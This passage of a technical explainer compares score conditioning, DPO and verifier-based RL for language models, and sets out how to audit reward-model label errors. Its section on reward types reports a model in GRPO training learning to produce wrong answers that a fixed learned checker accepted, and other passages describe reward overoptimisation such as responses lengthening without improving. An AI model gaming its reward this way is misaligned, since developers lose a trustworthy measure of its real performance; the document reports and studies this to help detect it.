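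### Do reward-model labels hold steering back?

In Nvidia's comparisons, SteerLM 2.0 and iterative DPO shared a reward model, so its labels alone can't explain why one did better than the other on a given benchmark. Reward-model labels could still plausibly help explain why a steering method loses to DPO, because score conditioning uses the scores themselves and DPO mostly uses their order. But these comparisons can't confirm that explanation, and it doesn't seem to appear in published steering papers.

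Steering sometimes outperforms preference optimisation. MAT-Steer, which changes activations and uses human labels, beat DPO on HelpSteer. Nguyen and colleagues report that it matched or beat DPO trained on the full dataset while using less than 20% of the data.

A proper test would fill all four cells of the table at the start of this section, using the same prompts, responses and starting model for each. If reward-model labels are the problem, replacing them with verifier-checked labels should help score conditioning more than it helps DPO and narrow the gap between the two methods.

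### Requesting "at least this score"

Score conditioning may also trail for a reason that has nothing to do with label errors. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, point out that a model trained on a score bin learns to imitate the bin's average response. Let *q_g* be the distribution of training responses in bin *g*, and *p_θ* the model. The training loss can be split into two parts:

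$$\mathcal{L}_g(\theta) = C_g + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_g(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, g)\big)\Big]$$

*C_g* doesn't depend on the model, so training can only reduce the KL divergence, which is zero when the model copies the bin exactly. Every response in the bin counts equally, however good it is. If the remaining KL divergence is ε, and quality runs from *r*_min to *r*_max, then the model's average quality *J* and the bin's average *r̄* satisfy

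$$|J - \bar r| \le (r_{\max} - r_{\min})\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

If quality ranges from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.02, the model's average quality is within 0.1 of the bin's average. The same limit gave 66% accuracy in the example with 1,000 answers, where each answer was either right or wrong rather than graded. This limit applies even when every label is correct.

Li and colleagues therefore make each request specify a minimum score instead of a range. A response with a non-toxicity score of 0.85, which would normally be an example of "between 0.8 and 0.9", becomes an example of "at least 0.6", "at least 0.7" and "at least 0.8". They also write the request in words, such as "Generate a response with a non-toxicity score greater than 0.80", so that the model can use what it has already learned about language.

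Li and colleagues acknowledge that the responses that satisfy the highest threshold are exactly the ones in the highest bin, so the same bound applies. Any improvement has to come from how the model generalises to new prompts after training on several thresholds.

The experiments used both kinds of labels. Toxicity scores came from the Perspective API, a trained classifier, while code scores came from running programs on tests and measuring their speed. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The toxicity figure is the average across prompts of the worst score among five responses, and the efficiency score is 0 for programs that fail their tests.

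| Training | Toxicity (lower is better) | Programs that pass | Code efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the best 25% | 0.113 | 63.5% | 0.515 |
| DPO | 0.119 | 63.0% | 0.507 |
| Score bins | 0.112 | 62.9% | 0.501 |
| "At least this score", in words | 0.104 | 69.4% | 0.610 |

Ordinary score bins did about as well as DPO with either source of labels, and the new method beat both. With Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, the new method passed 77.7% of code tests, compared with 71.8% for score bins and 67.5% for DPO. So score conditioning can do at least as well as preference optimisation, even with a classifier's labels.

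The comparison with DPO isn't entirely fair, because the methods didn't train on the same examples. For toxicity, the DPO pairs came from five new responses per prompt. For code, Li and colleagues chose the pairs with the largest differences in running time, which trains a model more directly for speed than for correctness. That could explain DPO's low pass rate.

They did run a good control for their own method. Counting a response towards several thresholds repeats the better responses more often, so they fine-tuned Qwen on the same repeated data without thresholds in the prompt. This model passed 72.7% of the code tests, compared with 76.4% when the thresholds were special tokens and 77.7% when they were written in words. Including thresholds in the prompt therefore helps beyond the effect of repeating better responses.

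Li and colleagues keep only thresholds above the median score. Including the lower ones raised Qwen's toxicity from 0.115 to 0.156. With five equal bins, only the thresholds at the 60th and 80th percentiles are above the median, so training excludes the lowest-scoring 60% of responses. This fits poorly with the idea that score conditioning gains by learning from bad responses as well as good ones.

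A third experiment, on music recommendation, used customers' ratings from 1 to 5. Each training example had a rating for only one album, so the DPO-based methods had to pick another album and treat it as rejected, even though the customer might have liked it too. One of these methods did worse than plain fine-tuning. Score conditioning needs only one labelled response per prompt, which makes it easier to use with feedback that developers already have.

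Methods that label fresh samples still did better than any of these on code and toxicity. Qwen passed 82.6% of the code tests when trained with PPO and 81.3% with Quark, but training took 24.5 and 20.8 hours, compared with 12.4 for the new method. Quark uses ordinary score bins, which gave a pass rate of only 71.8% on fixed data. Generating and labelling new programs raised the pass rate more than switching from bins to thresholds did, and brought score conditioning almost level with reinforcement learning.

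## Measuring the errors in reward-model labels

The examples so far used a hypothetical reward model that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. A developer has to measure these rates, which vary with the reward model, the task and the language model whose responses it scores. Measuring them on a few hundred responses costs little compared with a training run.

### How to audit a reward model

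1. Sample several responses per prompt from the model that will go through training, using the training prompts and sampling settings. Other models make different mistakes, so their responses can give misleading error rates.
2. Get trusted labels for about 300 of these responses. For mathematics, an answer key does most of the work. A person then reads the cases where the key and the reward model disagree, plus a random sample of the rest. For helpfulness, several people rate each response without seeing its score.
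3. Score the same responses with the reward model, and compare the scores within each prompt.
4. Compute the false-positive rate, the false-negative rate and the rank agreement. To find the rank agreement, pair every correct response with every wrong response to the same prompt, and count how often the correct one has the higher score. Guessing gives 50%.
5. Split the results by difficulty, response length and attribute.

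The table shows why both kinds of measure are useful. A reward model scores four answers to each of two problems, and the developer labels every answer that scores above 1 "high".

| Answer | Score on problem A | Label | Score on problem B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.1 | High | 5.1 | High |
| Wrong | 1.4 | High | 4.4 | High |
| Correct | 0.9 | Low | 3.9 | High |
| Wrong | −0.3 | Low | 2.7 | High |

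On both problems, three of the four correct–wrong pairs are in the right order, so rank agreement is 75%. But problem B's scores are all 3 points higher, so it has two false positives and no false negatives, while problem A has one of each. Rank agreement is more useful for DPO, where such a shift cancels, and the error rates are more useful for score conditioning or filtering by a threshold. It's best to choose the threshold on one half of the sample and measure the error rates on the other, since a threshold tuned to particular responses will look better on those than on new ones.

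For helpfulness and other attributes that come in degrees, the correlation between predicted and human scores replaces the two error rates. Human scores for these attributes are also noisy, as the modest agreement between HelpSteer2-Preference's raters showed, so a reward model that disagrees with one rater isn't necessarily wrong.

Splitting the results can reveal errors that don't show in the overall figures. If rank agreement is 90% when the correct answer is longer and 60% when it is shorter, the reward model is partly measuring length. A model with several outputs may also predict verbosity well but correctness badly.

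### How precise a sample of 300 is

For an error rate *p̂* measured on *n* independent responses, the usual 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

Suppose 90 of the 300 responses are correct and 210 are wrong, and the reward model has the error rates from the running example. It mislabels 9 correct answers and 42 wrong ones, or 17% of the total. The standard error is 0.0217, so the margin is 4.3 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from about 13% to 21%.

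The other rates are less precise because each uses only part of the sample.

| Quantity | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All label errors | 51 of 300 | 17% | 13% to 21% |
| False-positive rate | 42 of 210 | 20% | 15% to 25% |
| False-negative rate | 9 of 90 | 10% | 4% to 16% |
| Label precision | 81 of 123 | 66% | 57% to 74% |

Label precision, which limits what a score-conditioned model can achieve, has the widest interval of the four. Still, 300 responses are enough to distinguish 66% precision from 90%.

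The confidence interval formula is unreliable when errors are very rare. If a labeller makes no mistakes on 300 responses, the formula gives an interval of zero width, but the true error rate could still be 1%. A labeller with that error rate would make no mistakes on 300 responses about 5% of the time.

Responses to the same prompt also aren't independent. A reward model that accepts one wrong answer to a problem will often accept another. With 75 prompts, four responses each and a correlation of 0.3 between errors on the same prompt, the variance is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times as large. The margin of error on the 17% figure then grows from 4.3 points to 5.9. Using more prompts with fewer responses each would reduce the margin, but measuring rank agreement requires at least one correct and one wrong response per prompt.

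Splitting the sample widens the intervals further. With three difficulty levels of 100 responses each, an error rate of 17% has a margin of error of at least 7 points. That is precise enough to show that a reward model fails on hard problems, but not to detect a difference of a few points.

### Measured errors on mathematics

For *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025) needed a reward model to build preference pairs, so they tested several of RewardBench's top models. For each of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K's test set, a language model wrote a solution, and each reward model scored both this solution and the reference solution. The researchers then counted how often a wrong solution scored higher than the reference.

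They chose Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which made this mistake in about 3% of cases on GSM8K and on 136 of 4,919 problems (2.76%) from MetaMathQA, a larger mathematics dataset. The worst candidate, the original Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, made it in over 12% of cases on GSM8K.

These percentages greatly understate how likely a reward model is to overrate a wrong solution, because the denominator includes all the correct solutions. The table shows the rate among wrong solutions only, calculated from the study's counts for solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which solved more than 80% of the problems.

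| Reward model | Wrong and above the reference, as a share of all solutions | Share of wrong solutions scored above the reference | Share of correct solutions scored above the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-70B | 3.3% | 20% | 63% |
| URM-8B | 3.4% | 20% | 33% |
| Skywork-27B, version 0.2 | 5.2% | 32% | 49% |
| Skywork-27B, original | 12.2% | 67% | 97% |

Nemotron and URM make the mistake equally often, but they differ in the last column. Nemotron places correct solutions above the reference about three times as often as wrong ones, and URM only 1.6 times as often. Accepting every solution that scored above the reference would therefore improve the ratio of correct to wrong answers about twice as much with Nemotron's labels as with URM's. The original Skywork model places nearly everything above the reference, right or wrong. It may give higher scores to the way language models write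 solutions than to the way GSM8K's references are written.

A reward model's error rate also depends on which language model wrote the solutions. URM overrated 13% of Mistral-7B's wrong solutions and 20% of Llama's, so it was better at catching Mistral's mistakes. Its overall error rate was still 7.2% on Mistral's solutions, twice its rate on Llama's, but Mistral got 752 problems wrong and Llama only 220. Dokmeci and colleagues describe URM as struggling with Mistral's outputs. A plausible reason URM missed a larger share of Llama's mistakes is that a stronger model's mistakes are more convincing. If so, a reward model's false-positive rate could rise as the model in training improves.

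Dokmeci and colleagues limited the effect of such errors by checking the answers first. They kept only problems on which two or three of five solutions were correct. They then used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring correct solution as "chosen" and the highest-scoring wrong one as "rejected". The reward model's mistakes could therefore affect which solutions were paired, but couldn't cause a wrong solution to be labeled "chosen".

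### How the choice of responses changes the result

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, sampled several responses to each GSM8K test problem and scored them with a reward model. The scores of correct and wrong responses overlapped substantially, and some correct responses scored below wrong ones to the same problem.

They then built a test set by pairing a random correct response with the highest-scoring wrong response to the same problem, keeping only pairs in which the correct response scored at least 2 points higher. The reward model they used for scoring therefore ranks every remaining pair correctly. Yet across pairs, the scores of correct and wrong responses still overlapped heavily, so no single threshold could separate them.

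The number of wrong answers in each comparison also affects the measured accuracy. Suppose a reward model scores a correct answer above a random wrong one 90% of the time. If it has to score the correct answer above all of three random wrong ones, its accuracy could be as low as 0.9³, or 73%. The actual figure is usually somewhat higher, because a correct answer that beats one wrong answer is more likely to beat the others. Accuracy figures from tests with different numbers of wrong answers therefore aren't comparable.

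A developer can also check the finished preference pairs. Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, examined 12,580 pairs of model-written answers to ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A reward model's score had determined the preferred answer in each pair, and that answer was wrong in 58% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random selection. This rate also depends on which answers went into the pairs, so it doesn't show that the reward model is worse than chance on ordinary answers.

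Liu and Yan give a simple ratio for predicting, before training, whether DPO on such pairs will make the checked quality better or worse:

$$\rho = \frac{(1-p_c)\,\bar\Delta_{\text{agree}}}{p_c\,\bar\Delta_{\text{conflict}}}$$

Here *p_c* is the share of pairs in which the preferred response is worse on the checked quality. The two Δ̄ terms are the average size of the difference in that quality, one for pairs where the preference agrees with the check and one for pairs where it conflicts. A ρ below 1 predicts that DPO will make the checked quality worse. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, every difference is 1, so for the ARC pairs ρ = 0.42/0.58, or about 0.72.

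After training with plain DPO, the share of probability that the model gave to the wrong answer in each pair rose from 52.5% to 54.4%. When Liu and Yan removed the conflicting pairs, that share fell to 40.9%. The ratio predicted the direction of the change on all five datasets where it was below 1, and on the sixth, where it was above 1, plain DPO did no harm. These results cover answers already in the training pairs, not new answers the model wrote. The ratio also assumes that conflicting and agreeing pairs affect the model equally for a given difference in quality.

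The same check works for human labels. In HelpSteer2, people preferred the longer response in 57% of pairs. DPO on these pairs made longer responses more likely, which matters to a developer who wants short ones.

### What public benchmarks predict

Testing reward models takes effort, so many developers start with a public leaderboard. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. Most of its tasks have one correct response and three wrong ones, so random guessing would score 25% on them. About 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have trained on them.

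Overall scores hide large differences between skills. When the benchmark came out, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, one of the best reward models, scored 76.7 overall, with 95.8 on safety, 69.9 on mathematics and only 37.2 on precise instructions, such as a request to answer without using a certain letter. A developer who wants a model to follow such instructions would learn little from the overall score.

RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-*N* results well. Malik and colleagues had one language model write 16 responses to each prompt from seven test sets, then had each of 113 reward models pick the best response. Across the reward models, the average RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the picks. The benchmark's mathematics score predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well. These reward models ranged from weak to strong, however, so the benchmark is probably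 less good at ranking a few strong reward models of similar quality.

Benchmark scores were less predictive of results in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B with PPO using 17 of the reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine test sets, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models with very low benchmark scores gave worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced models about as good as the DPO version.

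Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped. These reward models had started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the model being trained was a Tülu model descended from the same base model. Results also dropped when a reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used for PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore suggest applying a good reward model's recipe to one's own model instead of simply downloading the top-scoring one.

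*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found a similarly weak link. The team trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, with four reward models of two sizes. Two of the reward models were trained on UltraFeedback only, and the other two on a mix of datasets. The last two columns show results after PPO. Before PPO, Tülu 2 scored 46.0 on GSM8K and 56.8 on average.

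| Reward model | RewardBench | Best of 16 | GSM8K after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

Replacing the smaller UltraFeedback reward model with the larger one added 5 points on GSM8K but only 0.6 on average. The reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the lowest result in both PPO columns.

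The training prompts also affected the results. When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO on GSM8K's own training problems, both 70B reward models raised accuracy on the test problems to about 62%. The 13B UltraFeedback model gave worse results on mathematics prompts than on UltraFeedback prompts, possibly because it judged unfamiliar prompts poorly. A public benchmark therefore helps rule out bad reward models, but choosing between good ones requires auditing them on the prompts and responses used in training, and ideally a short training run.

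### Signs of a label problem during training

An audit covers the model's responses before training, but training changes them, so developers should hold out a few hundred prompts with known answers and regularly check the model's accuracy on them during training. If the reward-model score keeps rising while accuracy stalls or falls, that is a sign of overoptimisation.

Ivison and colleagues trained their best model for three epochs instead of one. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is the judge, kept rising, but its accuracy on GSM8K peaked after one epoch and then fell. Its performance on IFEval, which checks explicit instructions with a program, peaked after half an epoch. Using AlpacaEval 2 alone to decide when to stop would have led them to train for much too long.

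Accuracy can also stall for harmless reasons. The model may have reached the limit of its ability on the held-out problems, or the reward may be improving something those problems don't test. Repeating the audit on new samples helps to show whether the labels are at fault. If the false-positive rate has risen from 20% to 40%, the labels are getting worse and the developer should go back to an earlier checkpoint. If it hasn't changed, something else is more likely to be the cause.

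Another sign of errors in the reward model's labels is that responses get longer without getting better. Length alone is weak evidence, because a hard problem may need a long solution. A developer can compare responses of similar length from before and after training. If the later ones are no better, the model has probably learned that longer responses score higher.

Gains may also disappear under a judge that doesn't share the reward model's biases. Shared biases are likely when the judge and the reward model come from the same source. Ivison and colleagues' reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4 also judged AlpacaEval. Weakening the KL penalty produced their highest AlpacaEval win rate but lowered accuracy on GSM8K. Human raters or a judge from another developer would be a better test. With 300 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is almost 6 points,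 so a fall from 65% to 50% would be a clear warning, but a fall from 55% to 52% could easily be chance.

Liu and Yan use a method that needs less compute because it requires no new responses. Every 500 training steps, they measure how the model divides its probability between the two responses in each training pair. If probability is moving towards the responses that fail verification, training is going in the wrong direction. This can give an early warning, but only of mistakes already in the dataset. To find new ones, the developer still has to sample from the model and check its responses.

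## Building verifier-checked data, and what it adds

An audit measures a reward model's mistakes on a few hundred responses. If a prompt has an answer key, tests or explicit constraints, a developer can check every training response to it and use the results as labels.

### How to build the data

1. Collect prompts that a program can check, and remove any that overlap with the benchmarks planned for evaluation.
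2. Sample several responses to each prompt, preferably from the model that will go through training.
3. Extract the answer from each response and check it.
4. For preference pairs or RLVR, drop prompts on which every response passes or every response fails.
5. Use the verdicts to select responses for fine-tuning, to build preference pairs, or as the reward in RLVR.

Extracting the answer is difficult because a checker that looks for only one format can miss correct answers. When Lambert and colleagues evaluated models on MATH, a set of competition problems, looking for the final answer in three different ways raised some scores by up to 10 points compared with using a single format. A checker that misses correct answers in an evaluation will also miss them in training data.

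Many developers therefore add a language model as a second checker. In *HSRM* (2026), a program first checked about 255,000 solutions, and a language model with the reference answer then reviewed the ones the program had not accepted. The review changed 7,788 labels, or 3.1%, mostly by recovering correct answers that the program had missed. It could not remove the program's false positives, because it did not cover the answers the program had accepted. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) kept only solutions on which a program and a language model agreed, which left 58,700 of about 65,000. The discarded solutions probably included many correct answers in unusual formats.

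How many prompts survive step 4 depends on their difficulty. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that *n* samples include both a correct and a wrong answer is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

With eight samples, the chance of getting both correct and incorrect answers is 99% for a problem the model solves half the time, 57% for one it solves 10% or 90% of the time, and 8% for one it solves 1% or 99% of the time. Taking 64 samples would raise the chance to 47% for a problem with a 1% success rate. Developers should also repeat the selection of problems during training, because a problem that is too hard at the start may become useful later.

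### One problem, three uses

Suppose the prompt is "A car travels 150 km in 2.5 hours. How far does it travel in 4 hours at the same speed?" The answer in the key is 240. Of eight sampled responses, two give 240, four give 600 (150 times 4), and two give 375 (150 times 2.5).

Fine-tuning on verified responses uses only the two correct solutions, so the training data doesn't show that 600 is a tempting mistake or that the model usually gets this problem wrong. A prompt with eight correct responses can stay in this kind of dataset, but the model has little to learn from it.

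For preference optimisation, the two correct and six wrong responses give up to 12 pairs. The number of possible pairs is largest when half the responses are correct, so problems of medium difficulty can dominate the dataset. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) describes a DPO dataset with 12 solutions per problem and a cap of 30 pairs, compared with the 36 that an even split would give. When all 12 solutions to a problem were correct, the researchers paired short solutions with much longer ones and preferred the short ones. This produced 33,703 pairs, nearly as many as the 37,149 correct–wrong pairs. These pairs make use of easy problems, but they train the model to write shorter solutions rather than more accurate ones.

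RLVR today often uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response with the others to the same prompt. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) gives the calculation for a group of eight:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8) + \delta}$$

*r_i* is the reward for response *i*, *r̄* is the group's average reward, δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and *A_i* is the response's advantage. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. In the car example, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one response had been correct, its advantage would have been 2.65, so rare successes get more weight. If all eight rewards were equal,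 every advantage would be zero, which is why step 4 drops such prompts.

Every token in a response gets the same advantage. A correct solution that contains a bad step therefore reinforces that step too.

| Use of the verdicts | What training keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for fine-tuning | The two correct solutions | The six wrong solutions and the success rate |
| Preference pairs | Contrasts between correct and wrong solutions | Most information about the success rate |
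| Reward in GRPO | All eight verdicts and the success rate | The responses themselves, once the model has learned from them and written new ones |

In all three cases, the two correct solutions count as equally good, even if one is clear and the other is a mess.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) compares filtering with GRPO using the same prompts, number of samples, optimiser and KL penalty. The two methods differ only in how they treat failed responses, which filtering drops and GRPO makes less likely, and in how they calculate their updates.

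*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) also gives both methods the same prompts. One round of fine-tuning on verified responses barely changed the accuracy of greedy decoding, even with the best of nine configurations. GRPO improved it, and raised the share of sampled answers that were correct from 42.5% to between 70.1% and 77.1%. Most of the improvement came from problems that the model had already solved occasionally. But GRPO had an advantage because it kept sampling new responses as the model improved, so several rounds of filtering would be a fairer comparison.

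Correct labels don't guarantee that preference pairs will help, either. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) sampled eight solutions per problem from a Qwen mathematics model. They kept problems with both correct and wrong solutions, which gave about 69,000 pairs, and used the pairs to train several other models with DPO.

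| Starting model | GSM8K, before and after DPO | MATH, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 61.7 → 77.3 | 48.5 → 53.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 78.8 → 87.9 | 61.2 → 56.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 20.0 → 44.5 | 10.1 → 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 82.0 → 77.6 | 42.2 → 34.6 |

The Instruct model got worse on both tests. Bad labels probably don't explain this, because a variant of DPO that also fine-tunes on the chosen solutions raised the same model to 84.2 on GSM8K and 42.6 on MATH. Plain DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair, and the extra fine-tuning works against that. The pairs also came from a different family of models, so they may have contained few of Llama's own mistakes.

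### Tülu 3, an early open test

*Tülu 3* (2024) is an older result but still one of the most fully documented tests of verifier-checked training. Lambert and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models, then ran DPO on preference pairs, most of them labelled by GPT-4o, and then applied RLVR.

The RLVR stage used PPO on 29,946 prompts: 7,473 from GSM8K's training set, 7,500 from MATH's training set, and 14,973 instructions with checkable constraints. Each type of constraint had its own checking function.

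| Model | Stage | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | DPO | 84.3 | 42.0 | 81.1 | 64.4 |
| 8B | RLVR | 87.6 | 43.7 | 82.4 | 64.8 |
| 70B | DPO | 93.5 | 62.3 | 82.6 | 75.9 |
| 70B | RLVR | 93.5 | 63.0 | 83.2 | 76.0 |
| 405B | DPO | 94.2 | 59.9 | 85.0 | 79.6 |
| 405B | RLVR | 95.5 | 67.3 | 86.0 | 80.7 |

(The 405B model's average covers a slightly different set of benchmarks.)

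The 8B model improved on all three skills that the verifiers checked, most clearly on GSM8K, where it answered about 44 more of the 1,319 questions correctly. Its average rose by only 0.4 points because other scores stayed flat or fell, including safety, which dropped from 87.2 to 85.5. The RLVR run took 65 hours on eight GPUs, against 10 hours for DPO.

Even the gains on the targeted skills may be slightly overstated, because Lambert and colleagues chose the final 8B checkpoint for its results on MATH and IFEval, and the training constraints came from IFEval's own list of constraint types. Some other 8B runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K but did worse elsewhere.

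RLVR hardly changed the 70B model. The model was already close to the ceiling on GSM8K, and its KL divergence from the starting model stayed well below 1 throughout training. The 405B model gained 7.4 points on MATH, but nearly half of that gain recovered what it had lost during DPO, which had lowered its score from 63.4 to 59.9.

Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's reward on GSM8K. The verifier's reward alone gave better results, and the added scores made the benchmark averages noisier. Starting PPO's reward-predicting network from a reward model still worked better than starting it from the DPO model.

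Using a verifier didn't prevent overoptimisation. When the team weakened the KL penalty, which let the model move further from its starting point, the model's average score usually fell.

Two of the team's DPO experiments suggest that better labels don't always help. In one, they generated more than 66,000 preference pairs for prompts with constraints and checked each chosen response with a verifier. About 26,000 passed. Adding those pairs to the training mix raised the IFEval score by only about 1 point and slightly lowered the overall average.

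A likely reason is that the verifier checked only the chosen responses. If the rejected response also met the constraints, the model could not learn from the pair how to follow them. The team built another set of nearly 20,000 pairs in which the rejected response answered a version of the prompt with one constraint relaxed, so that it would break the original instruction. Training on these pairs raised IFEval scores much more. A difference between the two responses in the skill being trained probably mattered more than verifying the chosen one.

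The other experiment is the comparison of five language-model judges described earlier, which kept the prompts and responses the same and varied only the labels. The models' averages differed by at most 0.7 points, and their GSM8K results ranged from 74.8 to 75.5. For comparison, changing only the random seed in 8B fine-tuning moved the average by up to 0.3 points. Choosing a somewhat better judge therefore made little difference, but none of the five judges had answer keys, so the experiment can't show what switching to a verifier would do.

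### Reward types in reinforcement learning

Hong and colleagues compared several ways of judging whether a response is correct, using the mathematics part of VerifyBench. Half of the responses are correct, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Checker | Sees the reference answer? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary reward models | No | 47% to 53% |
| Math-Verify, a rule-based program | Yes | 80% |
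| VerifyRM, a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters | Yes | 89% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted as a judge | Yes | 94% |

The very poor result for ordinary reward models is partly due to the task. They have to score responses without being given the correct answer, and their scores often aren't comparable across prompts. They might still rank responses to the same problem better than chance.

Math-Verify's lower accuracy came almost entirely from rejecting correct answers. It accepted 345 of the 549 correct responses and only 15 of the 549 wrong ones, for a precision of 96%. Qwen3-4B accepted 543 correct and 58 wrong responses, for a precision of 90%. Math-Verify would therefore give cleaner labels for selecting fine-tuning data, despite its lower accuracy.

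Hong and colleagues then trained two small models with GRPO on 10,000 mathematics problems. They used Math-Verify as the reward in one run and VerifyRM in another. In a third run, they used the Cooper method, which keeps updating VerifyRM during training with examples checked by rules. The table gives the average over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
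|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Math-Verify | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Fixed VerifyRM | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

(The figures are averages of the individual benchmark scores. For Qwen with the fixed VerifyRM, the paper's own average is 38.9, which doesn't match its five scores.)

VerifyRM was more accurate than Math-Verify before training, but using it as a fixed reward ruined both models. In the Qwen run, the reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120 while accuracy on MATH-500 collapsed, because the model had started producing wrong responses that VerifyRM accepted. A checker's accuracy on a fixed set of responses is therefore weak evidence that it will stay reliable during training, especially if its mistakes are easy to reproduce.

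VerifyRM takes the reference answer as input, which makes it a model-based verifier. An ordinary reward model works without that answer, so this experiment doesn't test one in reinforcement learning. Cooper's lead of about half a point over Math-Verify is too small to show which is better.

The choice of verifier matters more when answers are hard to compare. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares models trained with rule-based and model-based verifiers. Either kind was adequate on a dataset with many plain numerical answers, but a strong model-based verifier was highly important when answers were harder to check.

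### Comparing labels on the same responses

To isolate the value of verifier labels, researchers would need to label the same responses with a verifier and with an ordinary reward model, then train on each set of labels in the same way. No published study seems to do exactly this.

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, the comparison of rule-based and judge labels mentioned earlier, comes close for safety, because both sets of labels cover the same prompts and responses. A language model describes each prompt and response with a set of attributes, which the rules turn into a preference. The same model acts as the judge.

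This isn't quite a comparison of a verifier with a reward model. The researchers used a solver to confirm that rules with different verdicts never apply to the same case, but the solver can't check whether the language model described the response correctly. The rule-based system also selected the pairs, which may favour cases that its rules handle well. The researchers caution against treating the result as a general comparison of the two labelling methods.

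The closest evidence on correctness is Liu and Yan's experiment with science questions. DPO worked much better after they removed the pairs whose preferred answer was wrong, but this also made the dataset smaller, so the labels weren't the only difference.

### Gains from random rewards

A large gain from RLVR does not necessarily come from the verifier's verdicts. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correct rewards with progressively worse ones. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500.

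| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among 64 samples | 27.1 |
| An answer labelled incorrect | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box format | 13.8 |

Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* gives earlier figures: a gain of 24.6 points from rewarding correct answers and 15.8 from random rewards. In both sets of figures, random rewards produced most of the gain that rewarding correct answers did, without using any information about the answers.

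Other models responded differently. Qwen2.5-7B, a related general-purpose model, improved with every reward except the random one. OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct labels, while Llama models mostly stayed the same or got worse with spurious rewards.

Much of the difference comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency, before training, to write Python code. It did so in 65% of its solutions, even though it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it only 28.0%. Under random rewards, the share with code rose to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised overall accuracy by 10 points, to about 59.5%, so it can explain roughly half of the 21.4 points.

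Another test supports this explanation. Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, about half of the gain from training with correct labels. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

It is less obvious why random rewards would strengthen a useful habit. It isn't enough for most of the model's answers to be correct, because most of the answers GRPO penalises would then be correct too, and the average advantage is zero.

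Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 1% reaches it at 1.2%, while a token with a probability of 90% could rise to 100% without reaching it. Clipping therefore restricts random updates less when they strengthen what the model already tends to write. When the researchers removed clipping, the consistent improvement disappeared, although individual runs still improved or worsened by chance.

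The explanation is still unsettled. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. It also raises the possibility that Qwen2.5-Math had trained on problems very similar to MATH's test set.

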